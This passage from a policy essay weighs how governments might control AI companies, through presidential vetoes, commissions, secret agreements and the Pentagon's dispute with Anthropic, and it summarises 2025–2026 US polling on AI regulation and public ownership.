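| A president's veto, as at U.S. Steel | Voters | Voters, or Congress through impeachment | The list of decisions, but no reasons for a refusal | Hardly any |

Being elected gives the president a stronger claim to a say than the commissioners, who were not elected. But voters choose a president on dozens of issues at once, and they can't punish a second-term president at the polls for misusing a veto, because he can't run again.

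Making the commission independent creates the opposite problem, because voters who dislike its decisions have to wait for members' terms to expire if the president can't dismiss them. But if he can dismiss them, the commission becomes a slower version of the presidential veto. Congress can't remove this conflict, but staggering the terms would let each new president replace some commissioners without letting any president replace all of them at once.

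A secret agreement is by far the worst form of state control when judged by what the public can see. In 2006 a secret court began ordering phone companies to give the National Security Agency records of millions of Americans' calls. Only the few people who knew about the program could object to it until Edward Snowden's leak revealed it to the public in 2013. Two years later, a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorized it. An agreement about AI could be kept secret just as easily. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California is public, for example, but the contract that gives OpenAI's safety committee an approval right is not.

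An agency has good reasons to keep some details secret, such as instructions for getting around a model's safeguards. Those reasons don't justify hiding who made a decision or which law allowed it. The agency could publish that information immediately and release the technical reasons after the company has fixed the flaw in the safeguards.

The statute does best on all four questions, but only if the agency in charge issues formal orders rather than informal warnings like the one Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave U.S. Steel. Congress could make any instruction to an AI company unenforceable unless an official had put it in writing and cited the legal authority for it.

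### When a government wants the models for itself

Anyone who can stop a company from doing something it wants can also demand something in return for permission. A president with a veto over the sale of a developer could withhold approval unless the company supplied a model for monitoring political opponents. A licensing agency could leave an application unanswered for the same purpose. The danger is greater with AI than with steel because a capable model could do work that once required thousands of officials, some of whom might have refused.

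Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government might behave. The Pentagon was a customer that wanted fewer limits on Anthropic's product, and it could also label the company a national security risk. Cohen and Suzor's call for a separation of powers suggests barring any agency that buys or uses AI models from exercising safety powers over the companies that make them. Congress could also require developers to tell its oversight committees whenever an official asks them to weaken a safeguard.

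Defenders of the Pentagon can argue that it should decide how the military fights because Hegseth answers to an elected president and Amodei answers to no voters. That argument is strong, but Anthropic wasn't claiming a right to decide this for the country, since the government could still buy another company's model. A private company's refusal to help has some value as a check on the state, and that check would disappear if the state chose the company's directors.

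A government that creates such powers will hand them to its successors, so anyone designing a veto or a public fund should assume that the politician they trust least will one day control it. Schatz reports that some Democrats, including former Biden officials, want to use equity stakes like Trump's in the future, and that progressives are discussing how a Democratic president could apply the approach to climate and labor policy. They favor more safeguards than Trump has used.

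### What Americans tell pollsters

Opinion polls give some idea of which arrangements the public would accept, though they can't show who is entitled to decide. The polling company Verasight asked about several such arrangements directly in its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about regulation in general. The technology think tank ITIF polled people the day after Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic and reported the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026).

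| Pollster | Sample | Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Should the federal government be able to block an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk"? | 81% support, 19% oppose |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Who should generally have the final say in safety disputes? | Government 49%, companies 15%, not sure 35% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 849 adults | Should AI companies have to transfer 50% of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public"? | 69% support, 32% oppose |
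| Verasight, June 2026 | 841 adults | The same question, naming Bernie Sanders as the sponsor | 64% support, 36% oppose |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 68%, right amount 22%, too much 8% |
| ITIF, February 2026 | 1,976 adults | Should the government use emergency laws to make AI companies comply? | 35% support, 45% oppose |

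Support for blocking dangerous systems is high, partly because the question assumed someone had already found that the system posed a risk, and few people would want to release it after that. Deciding who makes that finding is harder. Barely half of respondents gave the government the final say on this, and more than a third weren't sure.

The result on Sanders's bill is weaker than it looks. The question described a share in rich companies without mentioning costs, and respondents had no "unsure" option. It described a transfer of stock but not the votes and board seats that come with it. Support changes a good deal when pollsters describe government ownership in general terms. International Business Times' *Trump Administration Is Taking Ownership In Private Companies* (2026) reported a poll in which almost half of Americans called partial government ownership of US companies a bad idea.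 Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025) found similar reluctance among voters in August 2025.

Americans want the government to act on AI but doubt that it will act well. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which about eight in ten US adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found similar distrust. But voters may fear the companies more. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52% named Big Tech as the greater threat to the country's future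 and 47% named big government, whereas in 2019 a clear majority had named the government.

ITIF's poll suggests that many people want companies and the government to limit each other. Of those polled, 67% said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even if the government disagrees. By 53% to 29%, respondents said AI companies should be allowed to keep their technology out of domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those views fit better with a regulator that has power over releases than with a government that runs the companies.

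It is doubtful how much politicians should read into any of this. The September poll that Gold describes surveyed 1,502 registered voters and was commissioned by a new organization that Bores launched. Democrats and Republicans alike wanted the public rather than Silicon Valley billionaires to decide AI's future, but the same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about.
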